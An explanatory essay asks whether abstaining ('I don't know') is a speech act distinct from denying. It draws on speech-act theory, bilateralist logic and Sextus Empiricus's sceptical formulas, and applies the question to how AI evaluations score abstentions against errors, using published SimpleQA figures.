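# Is "I don't know" a third speech act? Abstention, denial and the scoring of AI answers

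## What counts as affirming, denying and abstaining

A yes/no question can get more than two replies. Suppose a reporter asks an engineer at a car company, "Did the company know about the brake fault before the recall?" She might reply "yes", "no", "I don't know" or "I can't discuss that", and each reply commits her to something different.

"Yes" is an assertion, which puts it forward as true that the company knew. "No" is a denial, which puts the same statement forward as false. Both take a side, so the facts can show her to be wrong. "I don't know" is an abstention. It takes no side on what the company knew, but it does commit her to the claim that she lacks the answer. If she read a memo last week that settles the matter, she has lied. "I can't discuss that" is a refusal. She can say it honestly even if she read the memo, because it commits her only to the claim that some rule, perhaps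 from the legal department, forbids her to answer. "Probably, yes" is a hedge, which gives an answer and marks it as uncertain.

Research on language models often draws these lines differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and counts both "I don't know" and a refusal over possible harm. In its formal model, a system rates three things between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the system is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. If any rating is 0, the system abstains outright. The formal model's output is again a single number, which doesn't show whether the system lacked the answer or had a rule against giving it. The survey also describes "partial abstention", in which a reply declines to answer but then suggests an answer anyway. Such replies are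 close to hedges.

TAIRC's newsletter article *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues for separate terms because a shared label hides why the system stopped. That seems right, because ignorance and prohibition have different remedies. The engineer who doesn't know the answer can look in the files, but one under orders not to give it needs different orders.

### Speech acts, force and content

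Philosophers use the term "speech acts" for things that people do in saying something, such as asserting, asking and promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act more exactly as a type of act that one can perform by speaker meaning that one is doing so. "Speaker meaning" is the philosopher Paul Grice's notion. For example, a guest who glances at his watch to let his wife know that they should leave means something by the glance, but he would mean nothing by it if he were only checking the time. Promising is a speech act under this definition because a person can promise by meaning that she promises, but convincing is not, because the listener may stay unconvinced however hard the speaker means to convince.

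A speaker's words alone rarely determine which speech act they have performed. In *Speech Acts*, Harris, Fogal and Moss give the example "He should be here by now", which can be an assertion, a complaint, a threat or an order to fetch him. The usual account therefore separates content, which is what the speaker says, from force, which is what the speaker does with it. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut, but the speaker asks about it in the first, commands it in the second and asserts it in the third. Harris and colleagues add that recent work has undermined this division in places, but it is still the usual starting point.

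The difference between "yes" and "no" could be one of force, so that the engineer denies the content "the company knew", or one of content, so that she asserts "the company did not know". The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, listed affirming, denying and doubting among the many things one can do with a single proposition. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, thought that denying a statement is just asserting its negation and that a separate act of denial is unnecessary, as Schlöder explains in *Assertion and Rejection*. Schlöder disagrees, partly because people sometimes say "no" to a statement without committing themselves to its being false. On Frege's view, "yes" and "no" are one act with two contents, so abstaining could be at most a second act.

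Some linguists treat the content of a question as the set of its complete answers. For "How many doors are shut?" the set contains "none", "one", "two" and so on. "Between two and four" is a partial answer, because it narrows the set without picking a single member. The set for a yes/no question has only two members, so any answer that narrows it picks one of them, and a partial answer is impossible. "I don't know" leaves both answers open. It may well be a true assertion, but it is about what the speaker knows, and the question was about the company.

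People don't always abstain by saying "I don't know". If A asks where John spends the summer and B replies "Somewhere in Canada", B implies that he can't be more exact but doesn't assert it. In English, someone who says "I don't know about that" is often politely disagreeing rather than abstaining.

Whether a chatbot performs speech acts at all depends on one's theory of them. Harris and colleagues sort the theories into five families, based on convention, intention, the state of mind expressed, function or norms. On a simple intention theory, to assert something is to speak with the intention that the hearer believe it and recognise that intention, and it's far from obvious that a language model has such intentions. A function theory may require less. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a kind of utterance can get its purpose from the effects that led people to keep producing it. On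 this view, a chatbot's "no" might be a denial whatever goes on inside the program. People who test chatbots don't settle this question first. They have to interpret the words on the screen as a competent reader would.

### From a reply to a score

An AI evaluation is an exam for a model. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work into three parts. A dataset supplies questions, each with a target (the right answer, or guidance for recognising one). A solver puts each question to the model and collects the reply. A scorer compares the reply with the target and gives it a mark, and the software combines the marks into an overall score. When that score is the share of questions the model got right, it is called accuracy.

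UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives a worked example in which the question is "What is 18 * 7?" and the target is 126. The scorer takes the last number in the reply and marks the reply correct if that number is within one per cent of the target. "126" is therefore correct, and so is "127", since one per cent of 126 is 1.26. "I don't know" abstains and contains no number, so the scorer marks it incorrect, as it would "500", and adds the note "No number found in output". The scorer would mark "It is certainly not 126" correct, although that reply denies the right answer. The example is meant to teach programmers, and a serious evaluation would use something better, but it shows that a simple scorer can completely miss whether a reply affirms, denies or abstains.

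For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model that reads the question, the reply and the target and returns a verdict. It can distinguish "it is not 126" from "it is 126" and can recognise most wordings of an abstention. The effect of an abstention on the score then depends on how the labels are converted to numbers. Inspect has four standard labels, for correct, incorrect, partly correct and no answer, which it converts by default to 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. An abstention therefore gets its own label but counts the same as a mistake in the average.

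Binary scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

### Two claims and three kinds of axis

Someone who finds this unfair to "I don't know" may have two claims in mind. The first is that abstaining is a different speech act from denying. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus already held that his formulas neither affirm nor deny. The second is that evaluators should therefore score abstentions on a separate axis.

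"An axis of their own" can mean at least three things, and a real example helps to separate them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The top three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the bottom two are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
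| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score if an abstention earns 0 and an error 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an abstention earns 0 and an error −1 | −4 | −51 |

At minimum, the phrase means that abstention gets its own label. The grader sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained, as OpenAI's did. This labelling doesn't determine the score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, o4-mini still leads by 24 to 22, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers.

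It can also mean giving abstention its own value within a single score. If a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores 0, o4-mini falls far behind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that evaluators can get the same effect by scoring errors as 0 and giving partial credit for abstaining. With half credit, the two scores become 48 and 24.5, which are the scores in the bottom row of the table converted to another scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses this type of score for its own set of factual questions. According to its *All evaluations*, the score runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer.

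A single score of this sort still combines things that a reader may want to know separately. A model that answered every question and got 48 per cent right would score −4, the same as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52 per cent. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would score 0, higher than both of OpenAI's models. Since the shares of right, wrong and abstained replies add up to 100 per cent, it takes two numbers to describe a result in full, and no single score can do so, whatever values it assigns to the three kinds of reply.

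That is the argument for the strongest reading, a measure that evaluators report separately from the score. The abstention rate in OpenAI's table is one such measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced Artificial Analysis' question set, uses another, the hallucination rate, which is the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. If this means wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a rate of 33 per cent (26 out of 78) and o4-mini 99 per cent (75 out of 76). The program that always abstains would have a perfect rate of zero, so the rate is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

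The claim about speech doesn't by itself establish the claim about scoring. Evaluators routinely ignore differences between acts, and they are often right to. "126" is an assertion and "126, I think" is a hedge, but an arithmetic test can reasonably give them the same mark. SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, counts the faults repaired. For someone who wants only that count, a failed repair is equivalent to the model saying it can't repair the fault, even though they are different acts.

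The claim about scoring could also be true even if the claim about speech is false. Suppose a follower of Frege showed that "I don't know" is an ordinary assertion about the speaker. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together would still be better off hearing "I don't know" than a false "yes". When OpenAI writes that errors are worse than abstentions, it is making a claim about the harm replies do to people who rely on them, and that claim doesn't depend on a theory of speech acts.

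The difference between the acts fairly directly supports labeling abstentions separately from errors. If a speaker who says "I don't know" has given no answer, it is false to record the response as a wrong answer. Scoring the abstention takes a further premise about how much worse an error is than silence, and that varies with the case. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. When people reading the results disagree about these harms, or don't yet know them, reporting abstentions separately lets each reader decide how to weigh them against errors.

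## What Sextus Empiricus said his formulas do

Long before philosophers had the term "speech act", Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, explained how a person can speak about a question without answering it either way. Sextus was a Greek physician who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He belonged to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, whose name comes from the earlier philosopher Pyrrho. In sections 187 to 209 of his first book he goes through the stock phrases, or formulas, that they used, such as "no more" and "I determine nothing". (A reference like "I 192" means section 192 of that book.)

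Sextus divides investigators into those who think they have found the truth, those who say that nobody can find it, and the sceptics, who are still looking (I 1–4). A sceptic is skilled at opposing any argument with another that seems equally convincing. If someone argues from the order of the heavens that a divine providence governs the world, the sceptic replies that good people often fare badly and bad people well (I 32). When neither argument seems stronger, he suspends judgment (*epochē*), neither affirming nor denying (I 10). The formulas are what he says in that state. He uses them only for what Sextus calls non-evident matters, such as whether providence or atoms exist, and doesn't deny feeling cold when he does (I 13).

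### The formulas

"No more" is short for "no more this than that". A person who calls honey no more sweet than bitter seems to be making a claim about honey, and Sextus admits that the phrase can look like an assent or a denial. But he says the sceptics use it loosely, either in place of a question or in place of saying "I do not know to which of these I would assent" (I 191, translated by Patrick in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, 1899). Some of them turned it into a question, "Why this rather than that?" Sextus remarks that people often use one kind of sentence in place of another (I 189), as when they make a statement by asking "Who does not know the wife of Jupiter?" or ask a question by saying "I seek where Dion dwells".

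That is close to the modern separation of force from content, and Sextus uses the idea again for the formula "To every argument an equal argument is opposed". A sceptic who says this is usually reporting how the arguments he has examined have struck him. But some sceptics said it to one another as an instruction to find the opposing argument, so that a clever dogmatist would not talk them into giving up the search (I 202–205).

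The passage on non-assertion (I 192–193) is the most relevant to the difference between abstaining and denying. The Greek word is *aphasia*, the opposite of *phasis*, or assertion. Sextus notes that *phasis* has a wide sense, which covers both "It is day" and "It is not day", and a narrow sense, which covers only the affirmative. He says that *aphasia* is the opposite of *phasis* in the wide sense. If he had used the narrow sense, denying that it was day would have counted as non-assertion, just as abstaining does.

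In Patrick's translation, *aphasia* (non-assertion) is a condition of mind in which we say that we neither affirm nor deny anything. R. G. Bury's translation has "we refuse either to affirm or deny", but no rule stops the sceptic from answering. He is describing his present condition regarding the questions before him, and does not think that the nature of things forces non-assertion on everybody.

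"Perhaps" is another way of expressing non-assertion (I 194–195). In Patrick's translation, Sextus expands it to "perhaps it is" and says that this includes "perhaps it is not", because the speaker hasn't affirmed that the thing is so. An English speaker who says "perhaps" may be leaning towards yes, and one who says "probably" certainly is, but Sextus doesn't allow the sceptic to lean either way. He writes that if Plato accepts providence even as more probable than not, Plato is no longer a sceptic (I 222). A hedge such as "probably, yes" therefore counts for Sextus as taking a side.

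"I suspend judgment" stands for "I can't say which of these I should believe and which I should disbelieve" (I 196). The opposed views seem equally credible to the speaker, but Sextus adds that he doesn't assert that they are. "I determine nothing" means that the speaker is now in a state of neither dogmatically affirming nor denying the matters in question (I 197).

Sextus narrows the meaning of two formulas that sound much more sweeping, "All things are undetermined" and "All things are non-apprehensible" (beyond anyone's grasp). "All things" means the non-evident matters that the speaker has examined so far, and "are" means "appear to me" (I 198–200). He says listeners should supply the unspoken "to me", just as they understand "I" when a Greek speaker says "I walk" with the verb alone, because its ending shows who is walking.

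The nearest formula to "I don't know" is "I do not apprehend", which Sextus explains in a single sentence (I 201). In Patrick's translation, the sceptic stands aloof "for the present" from asserting or denying anything about the unknown matters under investigation. Sextus doesn't need to add "to me", because the speaker is already the subject of the formula. Several of his explanations contain a similar "now" or "up till now", because the sceptic is still inquiring and may yet find an answer.

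### Democritus and the Academics

The clearest evidence that Sextus meant to separate abstaining from denying is his comparison of the sceptics with the followers of Democritus, who also used the phrase "no more". Democritus, who held that only atoms and empty space are real, observed that honey seems sweet to some people and bitter to others. He concluded that it is neither, so he could call honey "no more" sweet than bitter. In Patrick's translation, his followers stress the negation in the phrase, whereas the sceptics mean that they don't know whether both appearances are real or neither is (I 213). Democritus therefore answers no to both "Is honey sweet?" and "Is it bitter?", while the sceptic answers neither question. If honey really is sweet, Democritus was wrong and the sceptic, who used the same phrase, was not.

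The Academics, the later heads of Plato's school and their followers, held that nothing can be apprehended. In Patrick's translation, Sextus says that they assert this decidedly, while a sceptic thinks it possible that some things may be apprehended (I 226). Yet the sceptics also use the formula "All things are non-apprehensible". An Academic who utters it denies that anybody can find out whether providence exists, but doesn't deny that it exists. The sceptic abstains on both questions. So "I don't know" differs from "Nobody can know", which is a denial that a single discovery would refute.

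The Academics also ranked appearances by how probable they were. A man who sees a coiled rope in a dim room may take it for a snake until he looks more carefully and notices that it doesn't move. The Academics would have him prefer the impression he has checked (I 227–229). The sceptic would presumably act on that impression too, but he regards his impressions as equally trustworthy as far as their nature goes, so he doesn't call any claim about the nature of things probable.

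Arcesilaus, who led the Academy before them, took no position on whether anything exists and preferred no view to any other. Sextus calls Arcesilaus's school and the sceptics' "almost one" in Patrick's rendering (I 232). The remaining difference is that Arcesilaus calls suspension good in itself, as a fact about reality, while the sceptics say only that it appears so to them (I 233). Sextus was describing competitors and may well have been unfair to them. His distinctions still hold, because they depend on what a person would mean by the words, regardless of who said them.

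### What the sceptic is doing when he speaks

According to Sextus, a sceptic who utters one of the sceptical formulas announces his own impression, without making any positive assertion about external realities (I 15). The formulas don't answer yes or no, but scholars disagree about whether announcing an impression is itself a kind of assertion.

Morison (2026), in *The example from PH I 13*, shows that Sextus rules out one thing a sceptic who feels hot might say, "I think I am not hot", but leaves open what he will say. Jonathan Barnes thinks he might fan himself and say "Phew!", Myles Burnyeat and Gail Fine think he might say "I appear to be hot", and Michael Frede thinks he might simply say "I'm hot".

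Burnyeat and Fine agree that the sceptic is acknowledging how things appear to him, but they disagree about whether this is a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that Burnyeat thinks it is not. He argues that the Greeks reserved the word "true" for what conforms to a real objective world, so a remark about mere appearance is neither true nor false. Fine thinks the sceptic does believe that things appear to him that way. If she is right, "I do not apprehend" is an ordinary assertion about the speaker, like the engineer's "I don't know" about the brake fault.

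In *The Beliefs of a Pyrrhonist*, Barnes (1982) denies that the sceptic is stating anything. A remark like "The tower looks round to me now" seems to show that the speaker believes he exists, that the present time exists, that there is a tower, and that it looks round to him. But this follows only if the remark is a statement. Greek philosophers had recognised for centuries that people also use sentences to do other things, and Sextus calls the sceptic's utterances *apangeliai*, which Barnes translates as "avowals".

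The model for an avowal is Wittgenstein's account of pain. A hurt child cries, and adults later teach it to say "I am in pain" instead. On Wittgenstein's view the sentence replaces the crying and doesn't describe it, so an adult who says it expresses pain without stating that he has any. Barnes suggests that the sceptic's "The tower seems round" may work the same way, if we are prepared to take talk of avowals seriously. The formulas would then look like a third kind of act, in which the speaker neither affirms nor denies anything, nor describes himself.

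Others describe a more general non-assertive use of language. The usual reference is Charlotte Stough's 1984 paper "Sextus Empiricus on Non-Assertion", which Barney (1992), in *Appearances and Impressions*, in effect groups with the readings on which a sceptic's talk of appearances passes no judgment. Mark McPherran added in 1987 that non-assertion has no separate language with its own grammar. As Lozano-Vásquez (2020), in *Pyrrhonian Language*, quotes him, the sceptic and the dogmatist may use the same sentence but intend different things by it. Lorenzo Corti puts the point in terms of speech acts. He takes each formula to mean "It appears to me now that" such-and-such, which the sceptic expresses or confesses without affirming.

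These readings face two good objections. First, Barney doubts that there can be an appearance without a judgment when the subject is abstract. The formulas are mostly about arguments, and it is hard to see how an argument could strike someone as strong without his judging it strong, though it is easy to imagine honey striking him as sweet before he judges anything. Burnyeat concedes much the same for philosophical arguments. The second objection, which applies to Barnes, is that people have no natural cry for two proofs about providence that balance, as they have "Phew!" for heat. The best reply for Barnes is that people do shrug, and a shrug seems to express indecision without describing it.

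Lozano-Vásquez argues that the sceptic's choice of words still commits him to some truth, even when he speaks only about his own mind. Her best evidence comes from Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, whose sceptics say that they "know" how they are affected. Sextus is more careful in the parallel passage (I 200), where he has the sceptic merely "suppose" that he has apprehended nothing so far. That weakens the objection against Sextus but doesn't remove it, since supposing something about oneself still looks like taking a view.

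The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours Frede's interpretation, in which the sceptic has many everyday beliefs, as long as they simply come to him and he hasn't reached them by weighing reasons. He could even believe that everything is non-apprehensible, as a result of long experience of arguments that neither side won. The entry admits, however, that Sextus's instruction to read "is" as "appears to me" is a difficulty for this interpretation, and adds that suspending judgment between the interpretations can seem rational.

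Close reading probably won't end this dispute, because Sextus wasn't trying to settle it. He calls non-assertion a condition of mind and has no theory of speech acts. He says that sceptics speak loosely and that it doesn't suit them to quarrel over expressions (I 207). Barney warns against assuming that he has an unspoken theory of appearance, and the warning applies equally to assertion. Sextus firmly distinguishes abstaining from denying, but readers need a theory of speech acts from elsewhere to decide whether the abstainer performs a third act or makes an assertion about himself.

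### Does "I determine nothing" refute itself?

An old objection to the sceptic is that if he puts forward "I determine nothing" as true, he has determined at least one thing, so the formula is false.

Sextus answers by defining "determining" as putting forward something non-evident and assenting to it, which is more than merely stating something (I 197). When a sceptic says "I determine nothing", he is speaking about his own state of mind, which is not one of the non-evident matters that philosophers investigate. He therefore doesn't determine anything by saying it, and the formula is true of a sceptic who has determined nothing else.

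His other answer is that the formulas are among the things they cast doubt on, and may cancel themselves, just as a purgative drug leaves the body along with the humours it removes (I 206). Earlier he had compared them with the sentence "All things are false", which if true would be false as well. "No more" applies to itself in the same way, so it should be accepted no more than its opposite (I 14).

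These answers seem to conflict. The definition keeps "I determine nothing" from contradicting itself by making it a remark about the speaker, while the purgative comparison includes the formulas among the things Sextus doubts. They can perhaps be reconciled as replies to different opponents. If the opponent accepts that the sceptic is only announcing a state of mind, the formula contradicts nothing. If he insists on treating it as a doctrine, the sceptic can give it up along with all other doctrines and lose nothing he wanted to keep.

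The charge of contradiction therefore fails, but one can still object that the sceptic is asserting something. Sextus says that determining is more than stating, which leaves room for the sceptic to state something, and a statement about one's own mind can be an assertion like any other. Asking whether the formula could be a lie doesn't help much. A convinced Stoic who said "I determine nothing" to win an argument would be deceiving his listeners, but so would someone who faked a groan, and a groan isn't an assertion. The choice is again between Fine's reading and Barnes's. On Fine's, the sceptic has asserted something without contradicting himself.

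### Turri's criticism

John Turri uses speech-act theory against the sceptics. In *A Hypothesis Concerning the Appeal of Pyrrhonian Skepticism*, published as *Pyrrhonian Skepticism Meets Speech-Act Theory* (2012), he finds an implicit argument in several passages where Sextus demands a proof, then a proof of that proof, and so on. Its premises are that people who know something are entitled to assert it, and that people who are entitled to assert something can persuade their audience of it. The dogmatist can't persuade the sceptic, who always wants a further proof, so the dogmatist doesn't know.

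Turri thinks the mistake is in the step about persuasion. If I know that the road is icy and tell you so, and you don't trust me, I have failed to persuade you, but there was nothing wrong with my assertion. People sometimes assert things without trying to persuade. The hero of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* tells his guests that his story is true, that most of it will sound like lying, and that he won't argue about it. The "dialectical fallacy", as Turri calls it, is to treat a failure to convince as a failure to know. He thinks it is easy to commit because we usually assert things to persuade.

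This is a good criticism of the argument, but it has limited bearing on the formulas. Even if Turri is right and a sceptic has suspended judgment about providence for a bad reason, he still hasn't said yes or no when he says "I suspend judgment", just as a juror who abstains because she misunderstood the evidence has still abstained.

The sceptic can also deny that the argument is his. Turri allows that Sextus sometimes seems merely to report what he doesn't find convincing, but thinks the *Outlines* strongly suggest that we *ought* to suspend judgment. Barnes had noticed the same passages and thought them misleading. Sextus usually writes that you *will* suspend judgment, as something that happens to you when you have read the arguments on both sides. The passages Turri quotes end in unqualified conclusions, for example that it is impossible to know that some things are true. But at II 79,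 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sextus explains that he sets up such arguments to balance the dogmatists' own, and affirms neither that they are true nor that they are more plausible than the ones they oppose.

The drawback of this reply is that if Sextus is only reporting what happens in his own mind, he has given the rest of us no reason to suspend judgement with him. Someone who reads both arguments about providence and finds one much better has made no mistake that the sceptic can point out.

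### Equal arguments and missing information

Sextus suspends judgment because the arguments on each side seem equal to him, which is different from merely having no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Barack Obama, who presumably has no opinion on whether the entry author's mother is named Judith but isn't a sceptic about it, because he has never considered the question. To suspend judgment in Sextus's sense, a person must have considered the matter and must believe neither the statement nor its negation. The entry adds that the person must have looked at arguments on both sides, so finding a flaw in one argument for providence would not be enough.

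If someone did ask Obama for the name, he could truthfully say "I don't know", and he would be abstaining without suspending judgment. He could also find out by asking the author. The sceptic has read the Stoics and their critics, so he doesn't lack material, but whenever he finds a new argument he looks for an opposing one.

One case in the *Outlines* comes closer to missing information. When someone proposes a theory that the sceptic can't refute, Sextus has the sceptic reply that nobody knew this theory before the founder of its school was born, even if it was already sound. A sound opposing theory may likewise exist now without anyone having thought of it (I 33–34). Here the sceptic has no opposing argument, only the thought that there could be one. He is still weighing two sides, though one is empty for the moment, and his position differs from that of someone who has never learned the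 fact.

Scholars also disagree about how far the formulas apply to ordinary life. Barnes, borrowing a term from the ancient physician Galen, calls a sceptic "rustic" if he suspends judgment on every question. An "urbane" sceptic believes most of what other people believe and suspends judgment only on philosophical and scientific matters. If someone asked an urbane sceptic when the library closes, he would give the time. If he didn't know, he would presumably say "I don't know", but he would not be using a sceptical formula, since Sextus reserves those for the non-evident things that dogmatists investigate (I 208).

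## Arguments from language and logic for and against a third act

Modern philosophers have the theories of speech acts that Sextus lacked, but their debate has mostly been about denial.

### Frege's argument for a single act

In *Negation* (1919), Frege argues that to deny something is just to assert its negation. He holds that to judge is to acknowledge that a thought is true, where a "thought" is the content that a question shares with its answer. On this view, someone who answers "no" to "Was the accused in Berlin?" acknowledges the truth of the opposite thought, that the accused was not in Berlin.

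Frege argues on grounds of economy that a separate act of denial is unnecessary. A detective who has no idea where the accused was can still assert "If the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder", so the words "not in Berlin" can't be her denial that he was there. Any language therefore needs a word like "not" that changes the content of a sentence without expressing a judgment about it. Frege can then explain a "no" as the assertion of a sentence containing "not", without adding denial as a third element.

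His account also needs one fewer rule of inference. If the detective learns that the accused was not in Berlin, she can use the familiar rule that derives B from "if A, then B" and A. If her "no" were a different kind of act, it wouldn't match the if-clause, and she would need a new rule to reach the same conclusion.

Abstaining still differs from denying. Frege separates grasping a thought from judging it true, because a person who asks a question has to understand it before deciding on an answer. A detective who says "I don't know" has grasped the thought about Berlin but has not judged either it or its opposite to be true. She may have judged a different thought, one about herself.

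### Saying "no" without denying

Timothy Smiley revived the rival view, bilateralism, in 1996. It treats asserting and rejecting as two acts. Smiley accepted that "not" changes content, but he thought the reply "No!" marks an act because, unlike "not", it can't go inside an if-clause. He also thought it reasonable to have rules for rejection. For example, a detective who asserts "If he did it, he was in Berlin" and answers "No!" to "Was he in Berlin?" ought to answer "No!" to "Did he do it?" According to Incurvati and Schlöder's *Weak Rejection* (2017), Smiley didn't think an extra act was wasteful if it accounted for more of what people say.

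It isn't obvious that his version accounts for more. For Smiley, and for Ian Rumfitt, who developed a logic of this kind in 2000, the same conclusions follow from rejecting a statement as from asserting its negation. Frege could reply that a theory should drop an act that makes no difference to what follows. But economy doesn't clearly favour Frege either. Schlöder points out that Kent Bendall showed in 1979 how to do classical propositional logic with assertion and rejection and no "not" inside larger sentences, which also requires only two basic items.

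Better evidence for a separate act comes from cases where "no" commits the speaker to less than a denial would. Imogen Dickie gives the exchange "Did Homer write the *Iliad*?" "No, Homer did not exist." The speaker would also reject "Homer did not write the *Iliad*", for the same reason. A follower of Frege might answer that she is objecting to the wording of the question, but that answer doesn't work for an example that Incurvati and Schlöder adapt from Paul Grice. Suppose A asks whether X or Y will win the election, and B replies, "No, X or Y or Z will win." If B's "no" were a denial, B would be claiming that neither X nor Y will win, and the rest of the reply would then imply that Z will. B is plainly not predicting that. B has no objection to the wording of "X or Y will win", which may turn out to be true, but declines to commit to it.

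Incurvati and Schlöder call this a weak rejection. They call a denial a "strong rejection" because it amounts to asserting the negation.

People can also reason from weak rejections, which Dickie had doubted. In another of Incurvati and Schlöder's examples, Franz chairs the seminar, so B accepts that if there is a seminar today, Franz is here. A asks, "Is Franz here?" and B replies, "No, not as far as I know." A then asks whether there will be a seminar. Saying yes would commit B to the claim that Franz is here, which B has just publicly declined to accept. To stay coherent, B must therefore reject "There will be a seminar" as well. This second "no" is also weak, because B hasn't said that the seminar is off. A student who took both replies as denials might miss it.

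Incurvati and Schlöder define the acts by what they commit the speaker to. If □A means "the speaker is committed to A" and ¬ means "not", they come out as follows:

| Act | Commitment | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting A | □A | committed to A |
| Denying A | □¬A | committed to A's being false |
| Weakly rejecting A | □¬□A | committed to not being committed to A |

The last formula is stronger than ¬□A, which means only that the speaker has no commitment to A. People have no commitment to statements they have never thought about, but someone who weakly rejects a statement has made it known that they don't accept it.

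Anyone who denies A also weakly rejects it, but a speaker can weakly reject A without denying it. This matters for abstention because a speaker can't coherently deny both A and not-A but can weakly reject both. Incurvati and Schlöder's model for their logic represents a speaker's position as a set of possible situations. The speaker asserts what holds in all of them and weakly rejects what fails in at least one. If A holds in some and fails in others, the speaker therefore weakly rejects both A and not-A, while still accepting that one of them is true.

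A bare "no" usually sounds like a denial. Incurvati and Schlöder treat this as a default that the speaker can cancel by adding words such as "not as far as I know". A witness who says only "no", meaning just to withhold agreement, therefore risks being understood as denying the claim.

Schlöder has a more general argument that rejecting can't just be asserting something else. Following Robert Stalnaker, he treats an assertion as a proposal to add a statement to what the speakers jointly take for granted. If the only way to decline a proposal were to make another one, nobody could settle any of them, so there must be some response that isn't itself a proposal. He concedes that this response could be acceptance rather than rejection, so the argument shows only that conversation needs some act besides asserting.

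### Four accounts of "I don't know"

Suppose again that a reporter asks the car company's engineer whether the company knew about the brake fault, and she replies, "I don't know." On the simplest account, she is asserting that she herself lacks the answer.

In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) describe "illocutionary denegation", which suggests another account. A speaker performs a denegation to make explicit that she is not performing a certain speech act. "I do not promise to come" is a denegation, whereas "I promise not to come" is a promise. On this model, the engineer makes explicit that she is asserting neither that the company knew nor that it didn't.

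She could also be weakly rejecting both statements. Or abstaining could be a basic move with its own rule, as in the dialogue games that the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin set out in *Fallacies* (1970). Each player in Hamblin's games has a store of statements they are committed to. Making a statement adds it to the store, and the move "no commitment" removes it, or keeps it out if it wasn't there. The store then lacks the statement (¬□A), whereas a weak rejection leaves a record that the player has refrained from committing to it (□¬□A).

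The table applies four tests to the engineer's reply.

| | Self-report | Denegation | Double weak rejection | "No commitment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reporter say "You're wrong"? | Yes, about what she knows | No | Perhaps, about the company | No |
| Can it be a lie? | Yes | No | It can be insincere | No |
| What does she owe afterwards? | To have been truthful about her ignorance | Nothing more | To assert neither answer, nor anything that implies one, unless her position changes | Nothing more |
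| How does it differ from silence? | It gives information about her | It makes her not asserting explicit | It puts her refraining on record | It changes her store, or keeps a statement out |

Schlöder discusses two examples that help show when "You're wrong" is a suitable reply. If A says, "The keys might be in the car", B can reply, "You're wrong! I checked." If A says, "For all I know, the keys are in the car", that reply is odd, because A was talking about what A knew, and B's search doesn't show that A was mistaken about that. The engineer's reply is like A's "For all I know". A reporter with proof that the company knew can't sensibly tell her, "You're wrong, it did", but he can say, "Yes, you do. You signed the memo." That contradicts what she said about herself, as one would expect if "I don't know" is a self-report.

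This is awkward for the idea that she weakly rejects both statements. Incurvati and Schlöder suggest that weakly rejecting the negation of a statement is a way of weakly asserting the statement, as when someone says "Yes, I guess so." *Weak Assertion* (2019) uses this act to explain the word "might". So if the engineer weakly rejects both, her reply should be close to "It might have known, and it might not have." But the reporter could answer "No, it did know" much more naturally to that than to what she actually said.

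Incurvati and Schlöder also discuss Seth Yalcin's observation that "I don't know" and "might" behave differently after "suppose". It makes sense to say "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining", because anyone can imagine not having noticed the rain, but not "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining". The words "I don't know" therefore seem to describe the speaker, and they keep that meaning inside a larger sentence. The engineer could say, for example, "If I don't know, I'll ask." By the test that separates "not" from "No!", "I don't know" counts as part of a sentence's content.

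The test of lying supports the same conclusion, because "I don't know" is a lie if the engineer has read the memo. If her reply were only a denegation, it couldn't be a lie, since it would truthfully make clear that she wasn't asserting either answer. Hamblin's move can't be a lie either, because his players' commitments need not match their beliefs. Weak rejection does somewhat better. Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, note that a person can say "can't say", and so express indecision, while privately believing one of the answers. The reply is then insincere, as an apology can be. But the engineer who has read the memo does something worse than express a state of mind she isn't in, because she tells the reporter something false.

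What she owes afterwards is harder to explain if "I don't know" is purely a self-report. Suppose she accepts that if the board received her report, the company knew. She says she doesn't know whether it knew, then a minute later, with no new information, adds that the board received her report in March. The reporter would have good reason to complain. The double weak rejection explains the complaint as it does the Franz example, because she has asserted something that implies an answer she had declined to give. A self-report explains it only with a further rule, such as the one Timothy Williamson defends, that people may assert only what they know. If she knew that the board had received the report, she could easily have worked out the answer.

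If the engineer finds the memo next week, she can answer "yes" without taking anything back, because her earlier reply was true when she gave it. Someone who had denied that the company knew would have to take the denial back. Hamblin's move is most useful when the engineer has already said "yes" and then says, "Actually, I don't know." She is withdrawing her earlier statement, and a rule that removes it from her store describes this directly.

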